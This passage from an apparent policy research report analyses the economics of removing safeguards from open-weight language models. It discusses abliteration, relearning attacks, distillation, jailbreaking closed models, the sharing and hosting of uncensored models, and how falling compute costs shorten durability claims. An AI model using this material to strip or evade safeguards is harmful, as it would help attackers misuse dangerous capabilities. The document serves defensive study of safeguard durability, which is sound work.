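An attacker who uses an **already modified model** only has to download it and check that it works. If the person who modified it preserved its general ability, it is as good as the original. Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models, so the price of a substitute for removing refusals oneself is close to zero for most levels of ability.

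In distillation, an attacker collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. For example, 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on them would add about $9.

To distill a stronger model, an attacker needs useful answers from it. A closed model with working safeguards won't write 100,000 answers about a dangerous subject, and its provider might notice the attempt. Distillation should work better for skills that can be taught with harmless questions, such as reasoning or programming. If the stronger model is open-weight and has no safeguards, the attacker can use it directly, so distilling it makes sense mainly when it is too large for their hardware.

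**A closed model.** An attacker may get help from a closed model by using a jailbreak or by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most that someone could gain this way. The closed model may be more capable than any open model, but its provider can block the jailbreak or the account, so it is a substitute only while the attacker can rely on it.

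| Substitute | Approximate cost | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| New model, 6.9 billion parameters | $47,000 | Same as the target, if training succeeds |
| New model like gpt-oss-120b | $6.3 million or more | Same as the target, if training succeeds |
| Base version | A download, plus about 50 cents of training for a small model | Nearly the same knowledge |
| Another developer's open model | A download and refusal removal | Lower or higher than the target |
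| Already modified model | A download | Close to the original, if the modification was careful |
| Distilled model | About $1,000 on the assumptions above | Limited by the weaker model and the answers available |
| Closed model | A subscription or usage fees | Often higher, but the provider can cut off access |

The costs exclude the attacker's own time and the hardware needed to run the finished model.

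### The marginal-risk argument

Developers use the same comparison to argue that releasing a model is safe. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond what closed models or existing technology, such as web search, already create. An open model that repeats facts from Wikipedia adds little risk, even if the question it answers is dangerous.

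Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step assessment. The assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes society's present defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the risk worse, considers how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this assessment to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. They add that incomplete studies may still be correct, but do not by themselves establish that open models increase the risk.

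Marginal risk can differ greatly between harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for non-consensual sexual images. People were fine-tuning open image models to depict specific individuals, and anyone could then run the result on a laptop or phone.

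These judgements date from February 2024 and depended on the models available then. The low rating for software flaws is out of date if Anthropic is right that the open-weight GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk.

OpenAI relied on marginal risk when it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave it more weight than for earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights. They found that another open model already came close to the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, while one well below them would need only lighter checks. They also complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those already available.

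If a release adds no risk because attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, a safeguard on it prevents little misuse for the same reason. A developer who claims that the safeguard prevents a lot of misuse has to accept that the release would have been dangerous without it.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that developers could justify an endless series of slightly riskier models by comparing each one with existing models. The paper accepts that such comparisons can be useful, but argues that deciding whether to publish a model by comparing successive open-weight releases is "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

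Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. The best open model scores 40, and experts believe a model that scores 60 would be capable enough to help a novice build a weapon. Seven releases, each 3 points better than the last, would raise the best open model's score to 61. Every developer would have followed the rule, and nobody could withdraw any of the seven models.

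Closed models make an even less stable baseline. A company might publish an open model because a closed one already gives attackers the same help. If the closed model's provider then fixes the weakness or withdraws the model, the open model becomes the attacker's best option, and its developer cannot take it back.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends studies that compare what people can do with an AI model and with no AI at all. In the example, a fixed limit below 60 would have stopped the series, however small each increase was. Tse and colleagues keep the comparison with existing models but want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated gains call for a different release threshold.

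The objection is convincing about release decisions, but it doesn't overturn the substitute-cost rule, because attackers can use whatever is available today, even if developers should never have published it. A developer deciding whether to release a model should consider the total risk, including the combined effect of many similar decisions. To estimate how much a safeguard would hinder attackers now, the developer should compare the model with current substitutes.

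### If one developer adopts strong safeguards, or all of them do

Suppose five developers publish equally capable models. Four add safeguards that cost $100,000 to break, and the fifth uses ordinary refusal training that costs $50 to remove. Attackers will choose the fifth model and pay $50, so the other four safeguards don't raise their costs. If the fifth developer adopts an equally strong safeguard, the cost rises to $100,000, unless there is another, cheaper substitute.

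Each of the first four could correctly conclude that its own safeguard was pointless because attackers would just use another model. If all four acted on this, the fifth developer's safeguard would be pointless too. Developers who consider only the effect of their own safeguard can therefore be discouraged from adopting safeguards that would work if everyone used them. The forum essay calls this a single-defector problem and predicts that it will affect both voluntary adoption and government mandates, since a developer in another country may not be bound by either.

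A developer that safeguards its model when others don't gains most if that model is clearly better than every open rival. The safeguard makes the extra ability harder to misuse until somebody publishes a comparable model without one. If that takes six months, attackers have to wait six months or pay to circumvent the safeguard. A developer with an average model gains little beyond stopping attackers who don't look for other models and reducing accidental damage by its own users.

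Even if every developer adopted safeguards, all earlier open models would remain in circulation. Attackers could still use the capabilities of those models, so the new safeguards would protect only the improvements made since. Those improvements could still be the most dangerous capabilities if older models can't give a novice enough help to cause harm.

Developers can also delay the release of a powerful substitute. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened access and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay left attackers with one fewer alternative to tampering with a rival model, but it gave no protection once the weights were public.

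## Accounting for tampered models that are shared

An already modified model is a cheap substitute because somebody else has paid for the tampering. In amortised tampering, one attacker pays to tamper with a model and later users get the result at almost no cost. If the attack costs $C$ and $N$ people use the result, the average cost per user is

$$\frac{C}{N} + R,$$

where $R$ is what each user spends on running the model. A $10,000 attack that serves 10,000 people costs a dollar per person, plus running costs. With the same number of users, even a relearning attack that needed $50,000 worth of specialist text would cost only $5 per person.

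This is an average. The publisher spends all of $C$, usually before anyone else benefits. A larger audience lowers the average per user, but somebody still has to be willing to spend the full $C$.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that abliterating the smaller Flash version took 2,200 GPU-hours, which Anthropic priced at $4,400. That is far more than a hobbyist spends on a small model, but divided among 10,000 people who share the result, it comes to 44 cents each. A business that charged $19.99 a month, like one of the applications Lin and colleagues found, would recover the $4,400 from about 220 monthly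 payments, before running costs.

### The most capable person willing to publish

Because people share tampered models, the attacker who matters is the most capable person willing to publish one, and that person may have no wish to harm anyone. Suppose $K$ people can break a safeguard, and each of them independently publishes the result with probability $q$. The probability that at least one does so follows the same formula as repeated attempts:

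$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^K.$$

If 500 people can tamper with a model and each has a 0.5% chance of publishing the result, the probability that a tampered copy appears is 92%. If only five people can do it, the probability falls to 2.5%. A developer can therefore make publication much less likely by making an attack too hard for most hobbyists, even if a few experts could still carry it out.

For refusal removal, both $K$ and $q$ are clearly high enough. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) studied ten base models and found that others had already published copies without refusals for nine of them. Nobody has measured $q$ for relearning. Someone able to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology might not share the result, either because they see no reason to or because they fear prosecution. An expert team like the one OpenAI simulated would help novices only if it published its model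 or somebody leaked it.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently. In practice a new tool could raise $K$ and a new law could lower $q$ for everyone at once.

### Downloads and copies

The developer of the one-command tool told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, according to The Irish Times. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model. The download total is the largest published figure for the use of tampered models, but the developer has a stake in the figure.

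Probably very few of them have close to the average number of downloads. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) examined monthly downloads of 45,588 text classifiers on Hugging Face. The 46 most popular, about 0.1% of the total, accounted for 94.85% of downloads, and more than 60% had no downloads that month. If downloads of the tool's models were equally uneven, three or four of them would account for over 12 million, and the rest would average about 190 each. Text classifiers serve a different purpose, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why $N$ should come from the particular model an attacker would use rather than from an average.

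The claimed count of 3,500 models by May is roughly plausible if it includes repackaged copies. The monthly figures from 10a Labs imply that producers had published around 800 originals made with the tool by early March 2026. Other people repackage each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, which would bring the total to about 2,700. The claimed 13 million downloads can't be checked against the 10a Labs survey, which counted only repositories.

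Even an accurate download count would be a poor estimate of the number of users. One person may download several versions of a model, and an automated system may fetch the same version every time it starts. But a service with thousands of customers can run on a single download, and nobody counts the copies that people pass on privately.

Independent data shows that people often choose modified models over originals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face model downloads to fine-tuned models and 7% to models modified two or more times. These figures cover all kinds of modification, most of them unrelated to safeguards.

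Most people who spread tampered models didn't make them. Only 24% of the producers in the 10a Labs survey also repackaged models, which usually means compressing them to fit on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Others made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 original models. A person who breaks a safeguard therefore doesn't need an audience or skill at distribution, because others will distribute the model if there is demand.

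Ease of use seems to affect demand more than the supply of models does. New applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140–188 a month by late 2025. According to 10a Labs, this growth began before the one-command tool appeared and coincided with improvements in software that makes models easy to install. One family of uncensored models powered 30% of the 1,643 applications.

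### Selling access to a tampered model

Some tampered models are too large for most people to run. Tom's Hardware estimates that renting eight H200s to run the full GLM-5.3 would cost about $30 an hour. At 100 tokens per second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, or $84 per million. Tom's Hardware suggests that such costs may be the biggest obstacle for would-be attackers.

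That is a fair estimate for one person using the machines alone, but a hosted service spreads both the running cost and the cost of the attack across its customers. The same GPUs can serve many people at once. If they served 50 simultaneously without slowing down, the cost would fall to about $1.70 per million tokens. In practice, each customer's answers would slow down somewhat, so the saving would be smaller.

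Commercial prices suggest that it is still large. One company in the 10a Labs survey charged $0.20 per million input tokens for an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter model. That model is much smaller than GLM-5.3, and companies usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so the two prices are not directly comparable.

In September 2026 a company began selling access to a modified GLM-5.3 through a web page and an API, according to TechCrunch and SC Media's summary, *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Customers therefore do not need the hardware or skill that the full-size model would otherwise require. The company's co-founder said the aim was to help defenders model attackers and move as fast as possible. Customers can add their own guardrails, and the company was working on preventing violence, but it had not yet introduced robust identity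 checks.

Hosted access restores some of the control the original developer gave up. The operator can screen requests, keep records and close accounts, and the authorities can order it to do so. The protection this provides depends on the operator, whose customers came because other services refuse them.

### What hosts remove

Hugging Face and GitHub can make tampered models harder to find. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) records that, as of May, Hugging Face prohibited content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code and reserved the right to moderate content outside its listed categories.

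These rules concern a model's purpose, which is hard to establish when the only change is that the model no longer refuses requests. The same copy can help a novelist, a security tester or a thief. GitHub judges AI projects in context, including how their makers market them, according to its *Synthetic media and AI tools*. GitHub told the Financial Times that it does not ban source code merely because it could be used to develop malware, since such code has educational value.

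Enforcement has been inconsistent. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for offensive cyberattacks. A month later, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that another altered GLM-5.3 by the same maker was still available to anyone who accepted its conditions. The maker claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and left up others marketed for attacks. If it removed the first model because of its label, makers can avoid removal by choosing blander labels.

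Removal can also be slow. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes image models of real people that were still available more than a week after another outlet reported on them. At 500 downloads a day, a model would have 3,500 private copies after a week, and anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere.

One major distributor had published 936 compressed models, 11% of all those in 10a Labs' survey, before its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. Copies of its models continued to circulate. Because distribution is so concentrated, action against a few large distributors would still affect more of the supply than action against the same number of producers. The effect might not last, since much of the distributors' work is automated and others could take it over.

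Removal can still reduce harm from people who make little effort. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip safeguards themselves, but that this is different from giving everyone unrestricted access to the models. Someone who finds no tampered copy in the first few search results may give up. By contrast, the log-in gate on some models released with *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* records who requests access but approves everyone automatically.

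### When sharing fails

The cost of tampering can be amortised only if somebody publishes the result and other people can use it. An attacker who needs secrecy won't publish. A state that restored a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject would probably keep the model to itself and bear the whole cost. It could still download anything hobbyists had shared, but it would probably avoid hosted services because the operator could read its prompts.

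Narrow aims also limit sharing. A model with its refusals removed appeals to fraudsters, extremists and people who write erotic fiction, so the many users with lawful or harmless purposes pay for copies that a few dangerous users can also take. A model that has relearned one specialised branch of virology interests far fewer people. If five people use the result of a $50,000 attack, the average cost is $10,000 each, but the first must pay the whole $50,000 without knowing whether the others exist.

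Size limits private use in particular. About 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a good laptop or a consumer graphics card. A tampered trillion-parameter model may attract very few downloads. Hosted services can run such a model for their users, but they need enough paying customers to keep expensive machines busy, and a model with a narrow and illegal purpose may never have that many.

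Users also have reasons to distrust a stranger's copy. Researchers found malicious code in two models on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had not flagged as unsafe, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. The one they examined, though, looked more like a demonstration than a real attack. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, describes another case in which loading an untrusted model repository can write an attacker's files to the user's disk, even if the user declines the software's prompt to trust it. File formats that store only numbers avoid some of these dangers, and well-known producers have reputations to protect.

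A shared copy that is free of malicious code can still give wrong answers. Its publisher may have made mistakes, exaggerated the results or planted errors on purpose. Novices can check whether a copy still refuses requests more easily than they can check whether its relearned knowledge is correct. Distrust of shared copies therefore strengthens safeguards that keep knowledge out of a model more than those that train it to refuse.

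Finally, every new model needs a new attack, because changes to one set of weights don't carry over to another. The tampered version of Gemma 4 that appeared within 90 minutes of release suggests that this barely delays refusal removal. Relearning takes longer, but the attacker can reuse the training text, which is the most expensive part. Suppose the text costs $50,000 to collect and the staged search described earlier costs $730 in computing for each model. Attacking ten similar models then costs $57,300, or $5,730 each, before labour. If the attacker publishes the text, other people can attack later models for little more than the price of the computing. A safeguard that relies on scarce data is therefore vulnerable to leaks of the data as well as of the tampered weights.

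### How far the comparison with copy protection goes

Companies that sell films and games face this problem too. Copy protection is meant to stop customers from copying a file that their own devices have to be able to play. Most customers can't break it, but anyone who can is able to post an unprotected copy for everyone else to download. Testing the protection on ordinary customers would therefore reveal almost nothing about how long it will keep free copies off the internet.

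Publishers still pay for protection that they expect somebody to break, because sales are often highest in the first weeks after release. A delay can be valuable for AI models too. Fasano and colleagues report that when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, those defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A safeguard that delayed a tampered copy by two months could give defenders a similar head start. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in two months.

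The comparison to a locked film works for refusal training and for unlearning that only hides knowledge, because anyone who downloads the model already has the knowledge in its weights. It fails for pretraining data filtering, which leaves no hidden knowledge to unlock.

The value of preventing most misuse also depends on the kind of harm. A publisher that prevents 90% of illegal copying has probably saved most of the sales it would have lost. Preventing 90% of misuse is similarly valuable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or abusive images. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the outcome may depend on whether one particular group's misuse is in the remaining 10%.

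The law also gives film companies more help than it gives developers of open-weight models. Distributing copies of a film without permission is generally illegal, while many open-weight licences allow people to modify a model and share the result.

### One safeguard, per attacker and per population

Even a true claim about a single attacker may be little help in estimating how many people will get a harmful model. Two hypothetical safeguards illustrate this. For each, 50,000 people want to misuse the model, and none of them could break the safeguard alone. The safeguards differ in how many other people, mostly hobbyists and researchers, could break them. Each person who could do so has a 0.5% chance of publishing the tampered model, as before, and 60% of the would-be misusers would find, trust and manage to run a published copy.

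| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Would-be misusers who could break it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Other people who could break it | 500 | 5 |
| Probability that somebody publishes | 92% | 2.5% |
| Misusers who get a tampered copy, on average | 27,600 | 740 |

Both safeguards stop every would-be misuser when measured per attacker, but the second is about 37 times better when measured over the population. The averages also don't show that either nobody gets a tampered copy or about 30,000 people do.

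For the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model, a per-attacker claim might be that one person trained in machine learning cannot raise the model's score to that of the unfiltered model with 153 million tokens of expert-chosen text and 1.2 billion tokens of training across 46 runs. A laboratory can test this directly. The corresponding population claim is that nobody is likely to publish a version that reaches that score within a stated period. Supporting this claim requires running the same experiment with the budget of the most capable likely publisher, and judging how many people have that budget and would share the result.

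The developer can check the population claim after release by searching for published copies and giving them the same knowledge test as the unfiltered model. Finding a copy that reaches the unfiltered model's score would refute the claim. Finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because people also share models privately.

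## Allowing for falling costs: how long a durability claim lasts

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them for years and tamper with them once computing is cheaper or better methods exist. One attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model costs $26 to $184 at 2026 prices, but the weights will still work in 2036. A durability claim in dollars therefore needs a date and an estimate of how long it will hold.

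### The arithmetic of a falling cost

Let $C$ be the circumvention cost today, and suppose that it falls by a factor of $g$ every year. After $t$ years it is

$$C(t) = \frac{C}{g^t}.$$

To keep out an attacker with a budget of $B$ for $T$ years, the safeguard must cost at least $B \times g^T$ to break today. Turned round, the same formula gives the time until a safeguard expires, meaning that the attacker can afford to break it:

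$$T = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}.$$

The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* applies this reasoning to open-weight models. It assumes that each year, better hardware lets a dollar buy 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3. Together these give $g = 1.4 \times 3 = 4.2$.

Over three years, costs fall by a factor of 2.7 at the slower rate and 74 at the faster one. To hold off an attacker with a $10,000 budget for that long, a safeguard must therefore cost about $27,000 to break today at the slower rate, or about $740,000 at the faster one. The author calls the slower rate a floor and warns that the faster one is uncertain, because algorithms tend to improve in sudden jumps.

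The cost of training a new model falls too. The essay's example is Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model that cost an estimated $10 million to train. If the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, the author expects training a model of that size to cost less than $100,000 in about four years and less than $10,000 in about six. The formula gives slightly shorter times of 3.2 and 4.8 years. If the cost falls by a factor of only 1.4 a year, it would stay above $100,000 for more than 13 years.

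### What happens to the running example

The table applies the essay's two rates to the computing costs of the 300-million-token attack, using the higher estimate where there are two.

| | Today | In 3 years, at 1.4 | In 3 years, at 4.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One attack | $184 | $67 | $2.50 |
| Staged search with 46 runs | $730 | $266 | $10 |
| Forty full attacks | $7,300 | $2,660 | $99 |
| Training the model from scratch | $47,000 | $17,100 | $634 |

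The filtered model largely withstood the attack, so breaking it costs more than the amount in the first row, though how much more is unknown. If $184 were the whole cost, the safeguard would need to be about 150 times as expensive to break to hold off an attacker with $10,000 for three years at the slower rate. At the faster rate it would need to be 4,000 times as expensive, which is impossible because training the whole model costs only $47,000. Even a perfect safeguard on this model would hold off that attacker for only 13 months at the faster rate, or 4.6 years at the slower one.

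These figures leave out text and labour, which don't necessarily get cheaper when chips do. If suitable text costs $50,000, as assumed earlier, the staged search costs $50,730 today and about $50,010 in three years at the faster rate, so the attacker saves almost nothing by waiting. However, the cost of text may fall suddenly when somebody publishes a good collection, and AI agents could similarly reduce the cost of skilled work.

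The essay also questions whether a $10,000 barrier matters much for biological weapons. Another $10,000 may not deter people who can pay to make and weaponise a pathogen, and laboratory costs may stop poorer attackers before computing costs do.

### Chip prices and rental prices

Epoch AI, the research institute whose figures the essay uses, now estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 each year since 2023. Using this rate instead of the essay's 1.4 raises the three-year requirement from $27,000 to $33,000.

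An attacker who rents pays the market price, which can also rise. IntuitionLabs' *data center gpu prices* cites a fall in one measure of H100 rental prices from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. That is a fall by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year, close to Epoch's figure for chips. But prices for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis. At those prices, the 8.6 GPU-hours in the lower estimate for the running example would have cost $15 in October and $20 in March.

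SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to demand from AI agents, open-weight models, and image and video generation. It also cites higher memory prices, which made servers more expensive and delayed new data centres. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier.

Advertised prices show the same problem over a longer period. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) groups GPUs by age and tracks the median price of each group. For chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, the median rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. If it had fallen by a factor of 1.4 each year, it would have been about $0.67. The comparison is rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month. The median for newer chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but these chips do more work per hour, so the price of computation may not have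 risen by the same proportion.

So 1.4 is not a floor over one or two years. Developers shouldn't count on the shortage lasting, though. SemiAnalysis says that only six months before its report, most observers expected rental prices to drop steeply. A shortage also hinders training a new model more than tampering with an existing one. SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s, and pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model took 128 GPUs, while the fine-tuning attack took two.

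### How fast methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more than estimates of chip performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three broadly similar estimates, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. One of them comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, or about 3 after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. That study measured the cost of running models, not training them.

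Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* gives a wider range for training, estimating that the computation needed to reach the same capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. The highest estimate, 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. It is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computation so far. The figure is an average across levels, weighted by the author's personal judgement.

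The MIRI measure is relevant because an attacker who trains a substitute has to match an old capability. But it may include gains from distillation, which an attacker can copy only with access to a stronger model. The next table combines a range of software gains with Epoch's figure of 1.49 for chips.

| Software gain per year | Combined $g$ | Cost today to hold off $10,000 for 3 years | Time for $100,000 to fall to $10,000 |
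|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.49 | $33,000 | 5.8 years |
| 3 times | 4.47 | $890,000 | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 14.9 | $33 million | 10 months |
| 60 times | 89.4 | $7.1 billion | 6 months |

The last figure in the third column is more than a thousand times what gpt-oss-120b cost to train, so no one could meet that target. If progress were that fast for three years, the cost of computing could not support a three-year durability claim for any current open-weight model.

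### Whether pretraining gains help someone who fine-tunes

Most of these estimates describe how much less computation a developer needs to build a new model. The essay applies the same rate to the cost of breaking a safeguard, which probably overstates how fast that cost falls. A person who tampers with released weights has to start from the model's existing architecture and what it learned in pretraining. They can still use better optimisers, better adapters, faster software and better-chosen text, but nobody has published an estimate of how much these improve fine-tuning attacks each year.

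It makes sense to use two rates. Let $S$ be the cost of training a similar model from scratch, and let tampering get cheaper by a factor of $g_C$ a year and training by $g_S$. Considering only these two routes, the attacker pays

$$B(t) = \min\left(\frac{C}{g_C^t}, \frac{S}{g_S^t}\right).$$

Suppose tampering benefits only from better chips ($g_C = 1.49$), while training also benefits from algorithms that improve threefold each year ($g_S = 4.47$). To hold off an attacker with $10,000 for three years, a developer needs a safeguard that costs $33,000 to break and a model that costs $890,000 to train. The safeguard figure is far below the essay's $740,000. The training figure rules out the 6.9-billion-parameter model and, narrowly, gpt-oss-20b, which cost just over $630,000. gpt-oss-120b, at $6.3 million, qualifies.

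Fine-tuning methods have also improved in jumps that a yearly rate doesn't capture. Quantised LoRA, introduced in a single paper, cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 16. In the experiment by Rosati and colleagues, a cheap preparatory change that needed no extra text or training erased the filtered model's measured advantage. A durability claim can therefore stop being true as soon as somebody publishes a better attack, even if rental prices are rising.

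### Whether larger models are harder to tamper with

Most of the cost figures so far concern small models, while the most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear in large ones. The essay's author assumes that circumvention cost follows a power law:

$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^k$$

Here $C_0$ is the known cost for a model with $N_0$ parameters, and $C$ is the cost for one with $N$ parameters. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to break if $k = 1$, and a hundred times as much if $k = 2$.

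In the conversion formula, $k$ is 1 if attackers need the same amount of text at every model size, below 1 if larger models need less, and above 1 if they need more. The author thinks values below 1 are plausible for many safeguards, because large models learn from fewer examples and might reconstruct a missing subject from related knowledge.

The table gives the $k$ that would keep out an attacker with a $10,000 budget for three years, at different starting costs for a 7-billion-parameter model. The essay's starting cost for *Deep Ignorance* is $200.

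| Cost at 7 billion | 70 billion, $g = 1.4$ | 70 billion, $g = 4.2$ | 700 billion, $g = 1.4$ | 700 billion, $g = 4.2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Values of $k$ much above 2 could not continue indefinitely. Developers often increase pretraining text in proportion to the number of parameters, so training cost grows with the square of model size. If $k$ stayed higher than that, breaking the safeguard would eventually cost more than training a new model.

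### The first measurements

When the essay appeared, its author knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size. Experiments that Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026 now allow a rough estimate. The table shows how many million tokens an attacker needed, at each of four model sizes, to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting medical papers. The values of $k$ below are calculated from the smallest and largest models, assuming that cost is proportional to parameters times tokens.

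| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million | $k$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| Document filtering and suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 1.8 |

With document filtering, the cost of the attack grew slightly more slowly than the size of the model. With suppression, which repeatedly trains the model to get worse at predicting medical text, the cost grew much faster. It rose about as steeply, up to 521 million parameters, when suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining, so the trend doesn't depend on one starting point. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that larger models may separate medicine from other subjects earlier in training, which would let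 the developer damage the model's medical knowledge without damaging its knowledge of other subjects.

A $k$ of 1.8 is encouraging, but fine-tuning the largest suppressed model on 2.09 million tokens costs only about three cents at the speed and price assumed for the running example. If the trend continued, the same attack would cost about $50 on a 70-billion-parameter model and about $3,000 on a 700-billion-parameter one, so someone with $10,000 could afford either even today.

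That projection extends a trend from four small models by a factor of up to 700, so it could be badly wrong. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model with only one random seed, and they changed the settings for suppression and token filtering at the largest size. The attacker also only has to match an unfiltered model's text prediction, which is a lenient standard. That standard rises with model size, because larger unfiltered models predict medical papers better.

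A second source of evidence is Rathi and Radford's finding that larger models need less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining computation. They increased the amount of text with the size of the model, so pretraining computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The falling share therefore means only that $k$ is below 2, not that larger models take less computation to attack. In their experiments, the share fell faster for RMU than for any kind of filtering. Glarou and Jaggi saw no such difference between RMU and document filtering, perhaps because they applied RMU to models they had already filtered.

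Rathi and Radford report that hiding medical tokens caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in their 1.8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. This means the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown grows with model size, but it measures how poorly the model predicts medical text before an attack. It doesn't measure durability, because it doesn't give the cost of training the model on the subject afterwards.

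For refusal removal, a model's size offers little protection beyond the need for bigger hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues used 10 steps for the smallest Llama model and 20 for one about 400 times as large, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.1, though they did not search for the fewest steps that would work. By the conversion formula, the computation for attacking the 405-billion-parameter model would cost only about 30 cents. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* similarly found that the number of abliteration variants an attacker has to try need not grow between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

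### What a temporary safeguard can buy

A safeguard that will eventually fail can still give other people time to prepare. The essay presents this as the best case for durable safeguards and uses three years as an example of a useful delay, without arguing that three years is the right length. The time needed depends on the harm. Developing new vaccines or improving the screening of DNA orders could take years. A developer who justifies a safeguard by the time it provides should say who will use that time and for what.

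If resistance turns out to scale well, the essay recommends concentrating on large models, because safeguards on small ones will soon be trivial to undo. New safeguards also have to be developed quickly. If one takes two years to develop and training costs fall 4.2 times a year, replacing a model like the 6.9-billion-parameter one will cost about $2,700 by the time the safeguard is ready, down from $47,000.

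A developer can use the formula to calculate when a durability claim expires. Suppose a test in November 2026 shows that breaking a large model's safeguard costs $50,000 in computing, and the developer claims that the safeguard withstands attackers with $10,000. If only chips improve, at Epoch's rate, the claim lasts until late 2030. If attack methods also improve threefold each year, it lasts until December 2027. Nobody knows how fast attack methods improve, so the developer should publish the earlier date and present the later one only as a best case.

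The claim should also lapse early if someone publishes a much better attack, a suitable collection of training text or an equally capable model without the safeguard. Otherwise, the developer can repeat the test with current methods and prices before the claim expires, and extend it if the safeguard holds. If the safeguard fails, the developer can warn the people who were relying on the delay and stop using the same safeguard to justify the next release.

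## Writing a durability claim and checking a published one

To repeat or check a durability test, a tester needs an exact record of what the first team did. Most models have no such record. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. Researchers who propose new defences make more durability claims, but they often leave out details an outsider would need to test those claims.

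### A sentence to fill in

A complete claim can fit into one long sentence:

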